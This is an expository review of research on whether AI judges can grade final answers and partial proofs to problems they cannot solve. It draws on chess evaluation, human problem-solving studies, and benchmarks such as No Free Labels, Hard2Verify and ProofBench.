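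Chess has no known rule of this kind. Shannon's rough substitute gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then adjusts for features such as weak pawns. He warned that it makes sense only in quiet positions. In the middle of a queen exchange, White is briefly a queen ahead, but the count is badly wrong because Black is about to recapture. Counting satisfied clauses in the logic puzzle fails for much the same reason.

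Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues later tested how well a neural network could play chess by judgement alone, without explicitly searching ahead. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), they trained the network to predict how likely each legal move was to lead to a win, and had it play the move with the highest predicted chance. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles. Very few of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it cannot have memorised most of the answers.

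This is a practical example of turning a judge into a solver, using an imperfect judge. The network learned its judgement from about 15 billion ratings by Stockfish, a leading chess program that, unlike the network, searches ahead. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed some 8,900 days to produce them. With the settings used to make the ratings, Stockfish solved 99.8% of the puzzles. The network became a strong solver by learning to approximate a strong solver's judgement well.

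Chess therefore shows that a judge need not be able to write out a completion, but it gives no evidence that a judge can be much better at rating than at solving. It may also make estimating look easier than it is elsewhere, because every game has the same rules and there are millions of finished games to learn from. Competition problems are meant to be unlike earlier ones. A judge can still estimate from experience how promising an induction or a pigeonhole argument usually is, but that experience may be misleading if the solution depends on one unusual idea.

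### How close solvers feel to a solution

People working on a problem judge their own partial progress all the time. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, measured how well they do it. In the main experiment, psychology students worked on school algebra problems and "insight" puzzles, with four minutes for each one. Every 15 seconds they marked on a line from cold to hot how close they felt to the answer.

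In one of the puzzles, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days, and the solver has to find the day on which they cover half of it. Many people start calculating, though they only need to notice that the lake is half covered one day before it is full, on day 59. The algebra problems were like "solve x/5 + 10 = 25", where a student who knows the method can see how many steps are left.

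On algebra problems that the students solved, the ratings rose gradually in the minute before the answer, while on the puzzles they hardly rose until the answer arrived. The difference was moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.35 between problem type and how gradually the ratings rose (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.26 in a smaller experiment that compared insight puzzles with step-by-step puzzles, such as moving discs between pegs.

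The students were also poor at predicting which puzzles they would solve. Before starting, they ranked five problems by how likely they were to solve them. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.40 with the results for algebra and 0.08, indistinguishable from zero, for the insight puzzles. The success rate among all the students predicted the results better, with correlations of 0.60 for algebra and 0.77 for the puzzles. The students were also overconfident. They expected to solve 59% of the puzzles but solved 34%, and they expected to solve 73% of the algebra problems but solved 55%.

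A year earlier, Metcalfe had run a study that the 1987 paper summarises. On 78% of the problems that people solved correctly, their ratings rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before the solution came. Ratings tended to rise more steadily before a wrong answer, so on the problems in this study, a growing feeling of progress was a mild sign that the person was heading for a mistake.

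These results fit the premise about estimates fairly well. A solver who knows a method can estimate how much work remains, but one who is missing the key idea has no basis for an estimate. The results are only indirect evidence about grading, because the students rated their own thoughts and did not read someone else's attempt. A flat rating on the lily puzzle may also have been accurate, since a student who has not yet noticed the doubling may have made no progress. Not every later experiment has found the same difference in ratings.

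### The attempt may supply the missing idea

The easiest premise to attack is that a judge who cannot solve a problem also cannot complete an attempt at it. The judge starts from the attempt, which may contain the idea the judge lacked. For example, someone might be unable to solve the five-point problem because they would never have thought of cutting the square into pieces. On reading "one half contains at least three of the points", they may see that a second cut finishes the proof, and so know exactly how much credit the attempt deserves.

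So a judge grades progress better when it can finish the particular attempt in front of it. The ability to solve the problem from scratch is not strictly necessary, and the disc example shows that it is not sufficient either. The two abilities usually go together, since a strong solver can finish more attempts of every kind, but a judge can have one without the other on a single problem.

A judge can test an attempt by trying to finish it. A correct completion shows that the attempt was worth something, at least if the completion makes real use of it. But if the judge fails, either the attempt is a dead end or the judge is too weak to finish it, and the judge may have no way to tell which.

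Suppose that half of the attempts are promising and half are dead ends, and that the judge can finish 30% of the promising ones and none of the others. After a failure, the chance that the attempt was promising after all is

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 41%

Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of being promising, and a judge tries to finish it and fails. If the judge can finish only a few promising attempts, the chance stays close to 50%, so the failure has taught it little. For a judge who can finish 95% of them, the chance falls to about 5%, and the failure is strong evidence of a dead end. A weak judge can therefore give well-founded credit to the attempts it finishes, but has to guess about most of the rest. Many attempts that need partial credit will be among the rest, particularly on hard problems, where even a good start leaves a lot to do.

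### False steps are visible on the spot

A judge can also learn a good deal about an attempt without any idea how it might end. If a contestant claims that any two points in a square of side 1/2 are at most 1/2 apart, the judge can reject the claim without knowing the rest of the solution, because opposite corners are about 0.71 apart.

In formal reasoning, checking a solution generally does not require the ability to find it. Katz shows that a computer can verify the complete record of a calculation through many small checks, each covering only a few neighbouring entries. A formal proof can also be checked in small steps, because each line either follows from earlier lines by a stated rule or does not. A judge may therefore reliably reject bad solutions to problems it could never solve, although ordinary written proofs are harder to check because their writers leave out steps they consider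 obvious.

Finding a false step rules out full marks but does not show how much of the attempt is still useful, because that depends on how the step relates to the goal. In the five-point problem, correcting that one number completes the proof. If the problem had asked for a proof that two of the points are at most 0.6 apart, correcting the same error could not have completed it, because the claim is false. Four points at the corners and one in the centre are all at least 0.7 apart.

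A judge who reads line by line has even more trouble with dead ends that contain no errors. Setting x true in the logic puzzle breaks no clause, and the remark about triangles in the square is correct. A judge who deducts points only for mistakes will grade both too generously.

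## Judging finished answers the judge could not have produced

A judge can check a formal proof or a filled-in logic puzzle piece by piece, but many finished answers don't contain the evidence that would show whether they are right.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) uses an accounting question of this kind. A company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 up front and $9,000 at the end of each year. What does the lease cost in the accounts for 2023? Spreading the $21,000 total evenly gives $10,500 a year, so the correct answer is $7,875 for the nine months that fall in 2023.

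Anyone can check this arithmetic. But a judge who believes the cost is simply the $3,000 paid in 2023 will find no error in it and still reject the answer. To see that the answer is right, the judge has to know the accounting rule, and a judge who knows the rule could have answered the question.

### A judge that solves the problem and compares

Suppose a judge works out its own answer to every problem and accepts an attempt only if the two match. Its verdicts are correct whenever its own answer is right. If its answer is wrong, it rejects every correct attempt, along with any wrong attempt that gives a different answer from its own.

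Now test this judge on equal numbers of correct and wrong attempts. If it solves a share s of the problems and its mistakes never coincide with those in the attempts, then

share of right verdicts = s + (1 − s)/2

| Problems the judge solves | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 90% |

The compare-only judge can't check anything, since all its verdicts come from solving. Yet the better solvers in the table are better judges, and each of them judges correctly more often than it solves. Because a judge with no checking ability produces both patterns, neither is strong evidence alone, although people have cited the first to argue that judging depends on solving and the second to argue that judging is easier. Accuracy on problems the judge cannot solve is more informative. On those problems, the compare-only judge is right half the time, or less if it shares mistakes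 with the attempts.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges tend to write their own solution and compare the attempt with it. On hard problems, when a judge wrongly rejected a correct answer, its own solution contained a mistake in 39% of cases.

### Verdicts on questions the judge got wrong

Krumdick and colleagues measured how well judges grade answers to questions that the judges themselves had failed. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test. Six language models answered all 200. Experts graded each of the 1,200 answers three times and counted an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of cases on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

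Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one of the two tests, the judge saw a correct and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. It did this twice, with the order swapped, and a changed choice counted as a tie. The experts had already graded the judges' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and the experts.

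| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, own answer as reference | Questions it got wrong, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

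Every judge agreed with the experts much less on the questions it had failed. When the same judges had a correct human answer to compare against, they graded answers to those questions well, as the last column shows. The questions are presumably harder, but this makes it unlikely that their answers are harder for anyone to grade.

None of the five judges did better on the questions it had failed when given its own answer than when given no answer. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 with no answer to 0.16 with its own, a drop within the margin of error.

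A judge that graded only by solving the question itself and comparing answers would have a kappa of zero or below on the questions it fails. Four of the five judges scored above zero, so they could apparently recognise some correct answers they had not produced. Part of this may be luck, because the experts graded only one answer per question from each model. A model that solves a question 40% of the time may have failed on the recorded try and then solved it while judging.

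When the judges graded one answer at a time on this task, a weaker judge with a correct answer to compare against did better than a much stronger judge without one. GPT-4o without a reference had a kappa of 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. Qwen 2.5 7B, a far smaller model, reached 0.54 and 0.56 with human references.

Judges can grade worse with a wrong reference than with none. The researchers edited the human references so that they led to a wrong result, and tested them on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa across the five judges was 0.21 with the edited references, 0.69 with the originals and 0.46 with no reference. With a reference from an unrelated question, it was 0.50, close to the result with none. The judges' errors were mostly rejections of correct answers that disagreed with the faulty reference, though occasionally a judge noticed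 the fault and overruled it. Faulty references also occur in practice. Of the 40 references that came with the MT-Bench questions, all written by GPT-4, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) reports a similar comparison in three languages. Without a reference answer, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding a reference answer reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with those of human annotators on the sample the annotators checked.

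A judge may do better when given the relevant knowledge, even without the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a judge's balanced accuracy on 500 pairs, which is the average of the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%. This judge scored 64.5% with no help, 85.2% with the relevant knowledge and 91.9% with the reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage is trivial, since a correct answer repeats it.

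### A current model without the data

The judges in *No Free Labels* are 2024 models, and current models could answer many of the questions those judges could not. But a strong model can also be unable to answer a question because it lacks the necessary information. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 under this condition.

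The 755 questions concern perovskite solar cells, which have a large research literature. A question might ask for the median efficiency of all published devices of a certain kind. The correct answers come from a database of 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems, all built on the same small model, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20% were correct.

| What Claude Opus 5.5 saw besides the question and answer | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
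|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Retrieved material | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Nothing | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |

The retrieved material, at most eight passages per question and mostly from papers, hardly helped. Eight passages can't confirm a median over hundreds of devices. When the question asked for a comparison between materials or a trend over several years, the judge did about as well as chance without the correct answer (a kappa of at most 0.09) and very well with it (at least 0.90).

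One of the six systems could query the database directly. It was the most accurate, but its mistakes were the hardest to catch. Without help, the judge accepted 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched the text of papers. When Han and colleagues showed the judge the queries and their results, the figure fell to 26%. The judge could then see, for example, that a query had computed a mean instead of the requested median. This error, like the false claim about the diagonal of a small square, is immediately visible.

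Two small open-weight judges, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, did little better than chance when they had only the question and the answer. Both rated the system that looked nothing up as the best of the six, although only 4% of its answers were correct.

### Hard problems and convincing mistakes

If judging depends on solving, better solvers should be correspondingly better judges. Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and 14 open models, using about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model tried every problem 64 times, and the average success rate across all 15 measured the problem's difficulty. Each model then judged a selection of these attempts without a reference answer. The selection included attempts by all 15 models, and half were correct where possible.

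Over all problems together, better solvers were clearly better judges, and the relationship was close to a straight line. It looked different at different levels of difficulty:

- On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, the straight line held, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On easy problems (80% to 90%), judging improved steadily with solving ability up to a success rate of about 0.9. Above that, small improvements in solving went with large ones in judging.
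- On hard problems (10% to 30%), better solvers were hardly better judges. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and in the other two subjects it stayed flat.

The result for hard problems does not fit a simple rule that judging accuracy rises and falls with solving accuracy. This may be because many models make the same mistake on these problems, so a judge that gets one wrong also accepts the common wrong answer. In verbal reasoning, the judges were right less often than chance on the hard problems, which shared mistakes would explain.

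The judges rejected more correct answers as the problems got harder, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no consistent trend. A judge that solves the problem itself and compares answers would behave this way, because when its own solution is wrong, it rejects correct answers but still rejects most wrong ones.

The share of wrong answers a judge caught depended on which model wrote them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Zhou and colleagues looked at examples and found that weak solvers often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without solving the problem. A strong solver is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the judge has to think of the missing case to find the error.

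If a judge throws out the attempts it thinks are wrong, a weak solver gains more than a strong one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points behind the larger Gemma2-27B before filtering and 2.5 points behind after GPT-4o filtered both models' attempts.

### Whether the judge's verdicts improve the answers

A judge can be accurate but useless. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts all its answers is also right 90% of the time, but nobody can use the verdicts to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

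Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore use a measure that they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose that 40% of a solver's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 correct ones and 18 wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 40% of all answers, so the gain is about 27 percentage points. A judge that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

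One study tested 37 models on nine tasks. Better solvers were more accurate judges, as in the other studies. But when models judged their own answers, judging brought only a small gain, which was no larger for better solvers. The gains were largest when the judge came from a different model family than the solver.

Shared mistakes are again a likely reason. The more a judge's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more of the solver's wrong answers it accepted. In *JudgeBench* (2024), for example, judges had to choose between a correct and a wrong answer written by the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 64% of the time when GPT-4o had written both answers, but only 45% when it had written them itself.

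Lu and colleagues suggest that the gains were also small because some newer models already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for a separate check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

General ability is also a poor guide to whether a judge will catch errors. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Most accepted almost all the feedback, and a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons did not predict how well it rejected bad feedback.

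### How much easier checking is than solving

The verification gap is how much easier it is to check a solution than to produce one. Bandyopadhyay (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* that systems in which a model evaluates its own work depend on this gap, usually without testing for it.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between judging an answer and producing it. The gap is computational when a short procedure confirms an answer that takes a long search to find. It is factual when someone recognises a name they could not recall, and aesthetic when people admire Shakespeare's prose but could not write it.

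The tasks that Lu and colleagues used differ in much this way. Judges brought larger gains on Sudoku, school mathematics and logic puzzles like the one with x, y, z and w than on science questions, everyday knowledge and matrix multiplication. A judge can check a Sudoku grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes, but checking a product of two matrices usually means multiplying them again.

#### Steps of olympiad proofs

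In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for a gap in competition mathematics. They gave 80 recent problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 and kept 200 of the solutions. Human experts with access to the official solutions graded all 1,860 steps and judged 58% correct, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake.

Each of the three models then judged the steps of its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a judge may not need to be as strong as the solver.

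The comparison is less favourable to judges than it looks. A judge that approves every step without checking is right only about the correct steps, so its score equals the share of steps that the solver got right, which is 58% across the whole collection. The result shows only that the three models did better than this low standard.

Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure because a judge that passes every step gets 50%. On the steps from all three solvers, GPT-5 scored 87%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83%, Claude Sonnet 4 71% and the older Llama 3.3 70B 54%. So the strongest judges did check the steps, even on problems where their own solutions often contained errors. The weak judges passed nearly every step. Judges that were better at solving hard problems tended to be better at grading, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need some minimum level of problem-solving ability.

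Weaker judges missed some errors that did not seem to require a full solution to spot. In one attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it for only one input. The experts rejected the step because one value cannot establish the identity in general. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly good open-weight judge, accepted it without mentioning the problem. A judge can therefore grade a solution wrongly even when it is easy to check.

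#### Recognising facts

Facts make a cleaner test because researchers can control which ones a model has learned. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. They tested each model repeatedly during training, asking it to state the facts and to judge whether proposed answers were correct.

The models learned to recognise facts before they could recall them. For a while, many judged proposed answers with accuracy well above chance but recalled almost nothing. When training continued on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly. This is good evidence that a judge can sometimes recognise an answer it could not have produced.

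The gap also appears in larger models. On basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%.

A judge that only solves and compares would get 75% at a solving rate of 50%. GPT 5.4 did 9 points better. Even if it correctly judged every score it could recall, it must have been right on about 68% of the others, where guessing would give 50%. So it recognised some scores it could not recall, but it was far from reliable about them.

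Recognition also depends on how plausible the wrong answer is. "The capital of France is Banana" is easier to reject than "the capital of France is London". Davidson and colleagues asked models about songs in the American charts and found that they were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. In their experiments with invented facts, a model retrained to replace an old answer with a new one gave the new answer when asked, but still accepted both as correct.

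Davidson and colleagues found a gap for facts, but Lu and colleagues found that judges added little on factual questions. The format probably accounts for much of the difference. Most of Lu and colleagues' factual questions are multiple-choice, so the solver, like the judge, only has to recognise the answer. The wrong answers came from other models, which makes them more plausible than a randomly altered score.

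### Why stronger solvers judge better even where checking is easier

The evidence that judging ability is linked to solving ability mostly doesn't conflict with the evidence that checking an answer is easier than producing one, because the first comes from comparing different judges and the second from comparing a judge's checking with its own solving. A good chess player and a poor one can both recognise a strong move more easily than they can come up with it, but the good player will still recognise more of them.

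An answer can contain some steps that a judge can check without being able to solve the problem and others that it can't. In the lease question, a judge that knows no accounting can check that three quarters of $10,500 is $7,875, but it can't confirm that spreading the cost is the right treatment unless it knows the rule. The more of an answer consists of steps like the arithmetic, the less the verdict depends on whether the judge could have answered the question. Written proofs fall in between, because some errors show in a single line, but to find others, such as a missing case, the judge has to think of something that is not on the page.

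Being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on someone else's attempt. *S2J* (2025) reports that models with similar solving ability were similarly good judges, and that better solvers judged better. But the models often misjudged attempts at problems they could solve. They would have made fewer mistakes by solving those problems again and comparing the answers.

*JudgeBench* found the same weakness in programming. Every model tested solved the programming problems from scratch more often than it picked the correct one of two solutions, even though guessing would have been right half the time. On the other subjects, the two rates were closer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) notes that one earlier study found a strong correlation between answering and judging, while another disputed it. The strength of the link may well depend on the tasks, given how much it varied with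 difficulty in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

### Human graders

Justin Kruger and David Dunning ran a similar test with people in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). Cornell students took an English grammar test, and a few weeks later those who had scored in the top and bottom quarters graded five tests taken by other students. The bottom quarter's grades had an average correlation of 0.37 with the real scores, compared with 0.66 for the top quarter's.

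This fits the pattern in the AI experiments. Marking an answer on a grammar test as right or wrong takes nearly the same knowledge as answering the question, so there can be little verification gap. Even after seeing better work, the weak students still overestimated how well they had done compared with others, while the strong students, who had underestimated their own standing, raised their estimates.

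Critics have questioned the study's best-known claim, that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. Krueger and Mueller argued in 2002 that two ordinary effects could explain much of it. Most people rate themselves above average, and test scores depend partly on luck. The lowest scorers had more bad luck than most, so even a sensible estimate of their own ability will tend to be higher than their score.

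The objection applies to how people rate themselves. It is weaker against the grading result, which compares the grades students gave other people's tests with the tests' actual scores. But that result comes from only 36 students and a single subject.

Peer grading, in which students grade each other's coursework, offers much larger samples. In *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (2013), Piech, Huang and colleagues analysed about 63,000 peer grades from an online course. One of their statistical models lets a grader's reliability depend on the grader's own score, so grades from stronger students can count for more. Coursework tests the idea less strictly than grammar does, because peer graders usually work from a marking guide, which gives weaker students some of the knowledge they lack.

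## Partial credit on proofs the judge could not have written

Most of the experiments so far had judges decide whether an answer was right. Testing judges on unfinished proofs takes more work, because experts first have to grade every proof on a finer scale. Ma and colleagues ran the most detailed test. Their collection, ProofBench, contains 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. Three models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, each wrote one proof per problem, and experts scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Most of the proofs were poor. o3 averaged about 2.9 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 about 1.8.

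The experts used marking schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from reference solutions, but they gave credit for valid proofs that used a different approach. On the 41% of proofs that more than one expert graded, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts could also see an AI model's judgment of each proof, which may have moved their scores closer to those of AI judges.

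### Six judges with and without help

Six models then graded the proofs under four conditions. They saw the problem and the proof alone, with a reference solution, with the marking scheme, or with both. The table gives the mean absolute error in points, and the bias for the conditions with neither aid and with both.

| Judge | Error, no help | Error, reference solution | Error, marking scheme | Error, both | Bias, no help | Bias, both |
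|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 | +0.92 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 | +1.03 | +0.30 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 | +1.57 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 | +1.50 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 | +2.58 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 | +2.61 | +1.82 |

Without help, all six judges gave the proofs too much credit. With both aids, o3's bias disappeared and its error fell by more than 40%, but GPT-4o still gave 1.82 points too many. Llama 3.1 70B, which Ma and colleagues tested separately, did even worse, with an error of 3.95 points without help and 3.21 with both aids. So a judge can be too weak to make good use of a solution it is given.

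A reference solution alone barely helped DeepSeek-R1, but the marking scheme more than halved its error. A reference solution shows one way to solve the problem, but the judge still has to work out how the attempt relates to it and how many points the overlap is worth. A marking scheme provides part of that analysis in advance.

Every judge except o3 graded better with the marking scheme alone than with the scheme and the reference solution together. Adding the reference solution made every judge give higher scores, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. This helped o3, which had been slightly too strict with the scheme alone (a bias of −0.38), but most of the other judges were already too generous.

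The help changed o3's scores much more than its ranking of the proofs. Ma and colleagues measured ranking with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two graders put the attempts at a problem in the same order and −1 if their orders are opposite. o3's tau was 0.44 without help and 0.50 with both aids, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 0.10 to 0.43. Tau is a coarse measure with only three proofs per problem, but the results suggest that without help o3 was nearly as good at ranking the attempts and much worse at judging how many points each deserved.

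### Changing how the judge works

The model and the material it received mattered more than the instructions. With both aids, o3 did best when the prompt let it apply the marking scheme flexibly (error of 0.96, against 1.10 with a strict prompt). Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the strict prompt (1.23 against 1.34).

Ma and colleagues also tried having the judge give a right-or-wrong verdict and list the errors before choosing a score. With this change, o4-mini's error fell from 1.37 to 1.25, but o3's rose from 0.96 to 1.07. Having a judge criticise and revise its own assessment made little difference. Taking the median of five o3 runs helped more, giving an error of 0.93, compared with 0.98 for an average single run. Ma and colleagues call this five-run judge, with both aids, ProofGrader.

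Even with a solution to work from, ProofGrader scored 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. Some of these errors came from misjudging how serious a mistake was. In one attempt at a 2024 Asia Pacific Mathematical Olympiad problem, DeepSeek-R1 based its whole argument on the claim that an expression is never negative. The claim is false, so the argument fails, but ProofGrader treated the claim as merely unjustified and gave partial credit. In another attempt, DeepSeek-R1 started badly, began again and reached a valid proof. Human graders score the final argument in such cases, but ProofGrader took off many points for the abandoned start.

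### Problems that o3 could and could not solve

Ma and colleagues suspected that without help, a judge can't tell how far a proof is from completion. To test this, they compared o3's scores with neither aid to its scores with both. They then split the problems by how well o3 had done as a solver.

- Where o3 had scored 2 or less as a solver, the judge without help gave 1.4 points more than the judge with help.
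- Where o3 had scored 5 or more, the judge without help gave 0.9 points less.

The two groups differ by 2.3 points, far too much to be due to chance. Ma and colleagues conclude that difficulty solving a problem directly impairs a judge's ability to assess partial progress on it. This is the most direct evidence that judging progress depends on solving, but it has a serious confound.

#### Hard problems also have worse proofs

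Proofs were presumably worse on the problems o3 failed to solve than on the ones it solved. A judge that pulls every score towards the middle of the scale gives bad proofs too much credit and good proofs too little. It will therefore seem too generous on unsolved problems and too strict on solved ones, even if its ability to solve a problem has no effect on how accurately it grades.

Take an invented judge that gives every proof 2 points plus half of what it deserves:

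| Problem | Deserved scores | Judge's scores | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 2.5, 3 | +1.5 |
| Solved | 5, 6, 7 | 4.5, 5, 5.5 | −1.0 |

The differences are close to the +1.4 and −0.9 that Ma and colleagues found, although the judge applies the same rule to every problem.

Their data contain a pattern of this kind. The judge without help gave 1.7 points more on proofs that the judge with help scored 0 to 2, and 0.8 points less on proofs that the judge with help scored 5 to 7. However, sorting proofs by one of the two scores being compared exaggerates the pattern. When the judge with help happens to score a proof too low, that proof goes into the low group and makes the other judge look generous.

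For the same reason, the reported correlation of 0.70 between proof quality and the gap between the two scores is weak evidence. If quality here again means the score given with help, two judges whose scores were uncorrelated and had equal variance would produce a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Whether a pull towards the middle explains the whole result depends on which proofs were compared. If they were only o3's own, the unsolved problems were the ones with bad proofs, so the split can't separate the effect of solving a problem from the effect of proof quality. If they came from all three models, the solved problems probably included some bad proofs, since DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 1.8 points. Those bad proofs would have reduced the average under-crediting on solved problems. For example, the invented judge's average difference shrinks from −1.0 to −0.33 if the deserved scores are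 1, 6 and 7. In that case, the observed −0.9 is a larger difference than a simple pull would predict, and solving ability may explain the rest.

The pull toward middle scores could also happen because the judge can't solve the problem. A judge that doesn't know whether a proof deserves 1 or 6 can avoid a very large error by giving 3 or 4. If this is the cause, the pull should be stronger on problems the judge can't solve than on those it can. Testing that would require comparing proofs of the same quality on both kinds of problem.

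In a smaller test, two small models wrote proofs for 36 problems, and about 70% of the proofs deserved zero. GPT-4o without help came within one point of the experts' grades on only 5.6% of the proofs, and DeepSeek-R1 on 11.1%. A judge that always gave zero would have come that close on at least 70%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had larger errors here than on the main collection, but o3's error without help was about the same (1.76 points, compared with 1.68).

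#### The judge had the experts' marking scheme

The judges with a marking scheme used the experts' scheme, so they also had the experts' division of points. To test how much this mattered, Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution and a different marking scheme.

| What o3 saw besides the problem and proof | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 |
| Reference solution and a new scheme by o3 | 1.20 |
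| Reference solution and a new scheme by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.16 |
| Reference solution and the experts' scheme | 0.96 |

Adding the experts' grading scheme to the reference solution reduced the error by 0.37 points, but adding a new scheme reduced it by only 0.13 to 0.17. So more than half of the benefit came from using the same scheme as the experts, rather than from having a list of steps to credit. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both schemes with the same prompt, so a difference in their quality is unlikely to explain the gap.

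The effect of the reference solution alone is therefore a better estimate of how much knowing a solution helps a judge. For o3, that effect was 0.35 points, about half of the full improvement from 1.68 to 0.96.

### Choosing the best of sixteen proofs

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the scores were useful for selecting proofs. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts scored all 464. Each judge then picked the proof it rated highest for each problem.

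| Selector | Average expert score of the chosen proof |
|---|---|
| o3 giving right-or-wrong verdicts | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Human oracle (always the best proof) | 4.62 |

ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the right-or-wrong judge and the best possible choice. It also beat methods in which o3 compared the proofs in pairs, even though some of these needed many more comparisons.

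The right-or-wrong judge did only slightly better than picking a proof at random. Ma and colleagues say this is because it can't rank the proofs it accepts, since it gives a nearly complete proof the same verdict as a perfect one. But a judge whose verdicts were always right would still choose a correct proof whenever there was one, so many of the verdicts were probably wrong as well.

This test also gives some evidence against the idea that judges without help only pull scores towards the middle. Doing so would keep the proofs in the same order, apart from ties caused by rounding, so it should hardly affect which proof scores highest. But o3 chose significantly worse proofs without help than with a marking scheme, so it must have put some proofs in the wrong order. The test doesn't show whether this happened mainly on problems o3 couldn't solve.

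### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To separate solving ability from proof quality, researchers would need equally good attempts at problems the judge can and can't solve. The experiment could run as follows:

1. The judge tries each of a set of new problems many times, because a single proof is a poor measure of whether it can solve a problem.
2. Researchers collect attempts by other solvers at every level from 0 to 7, including bad attempts at easy problems and good attempts at hard ones.
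3. Experts score the attempts without seeing any AI judgments.
4. The judge scores them too, once without help and once with only a reference solution.

Researchers would then compare attempts with the same expert score. If being able to solve a problem helps a judge grade it, a judge without the reference solution should grade a 2-point attempt less accurately when it can't solve the problem than when it can. Giving the judge the reference solution should close most of that gap.

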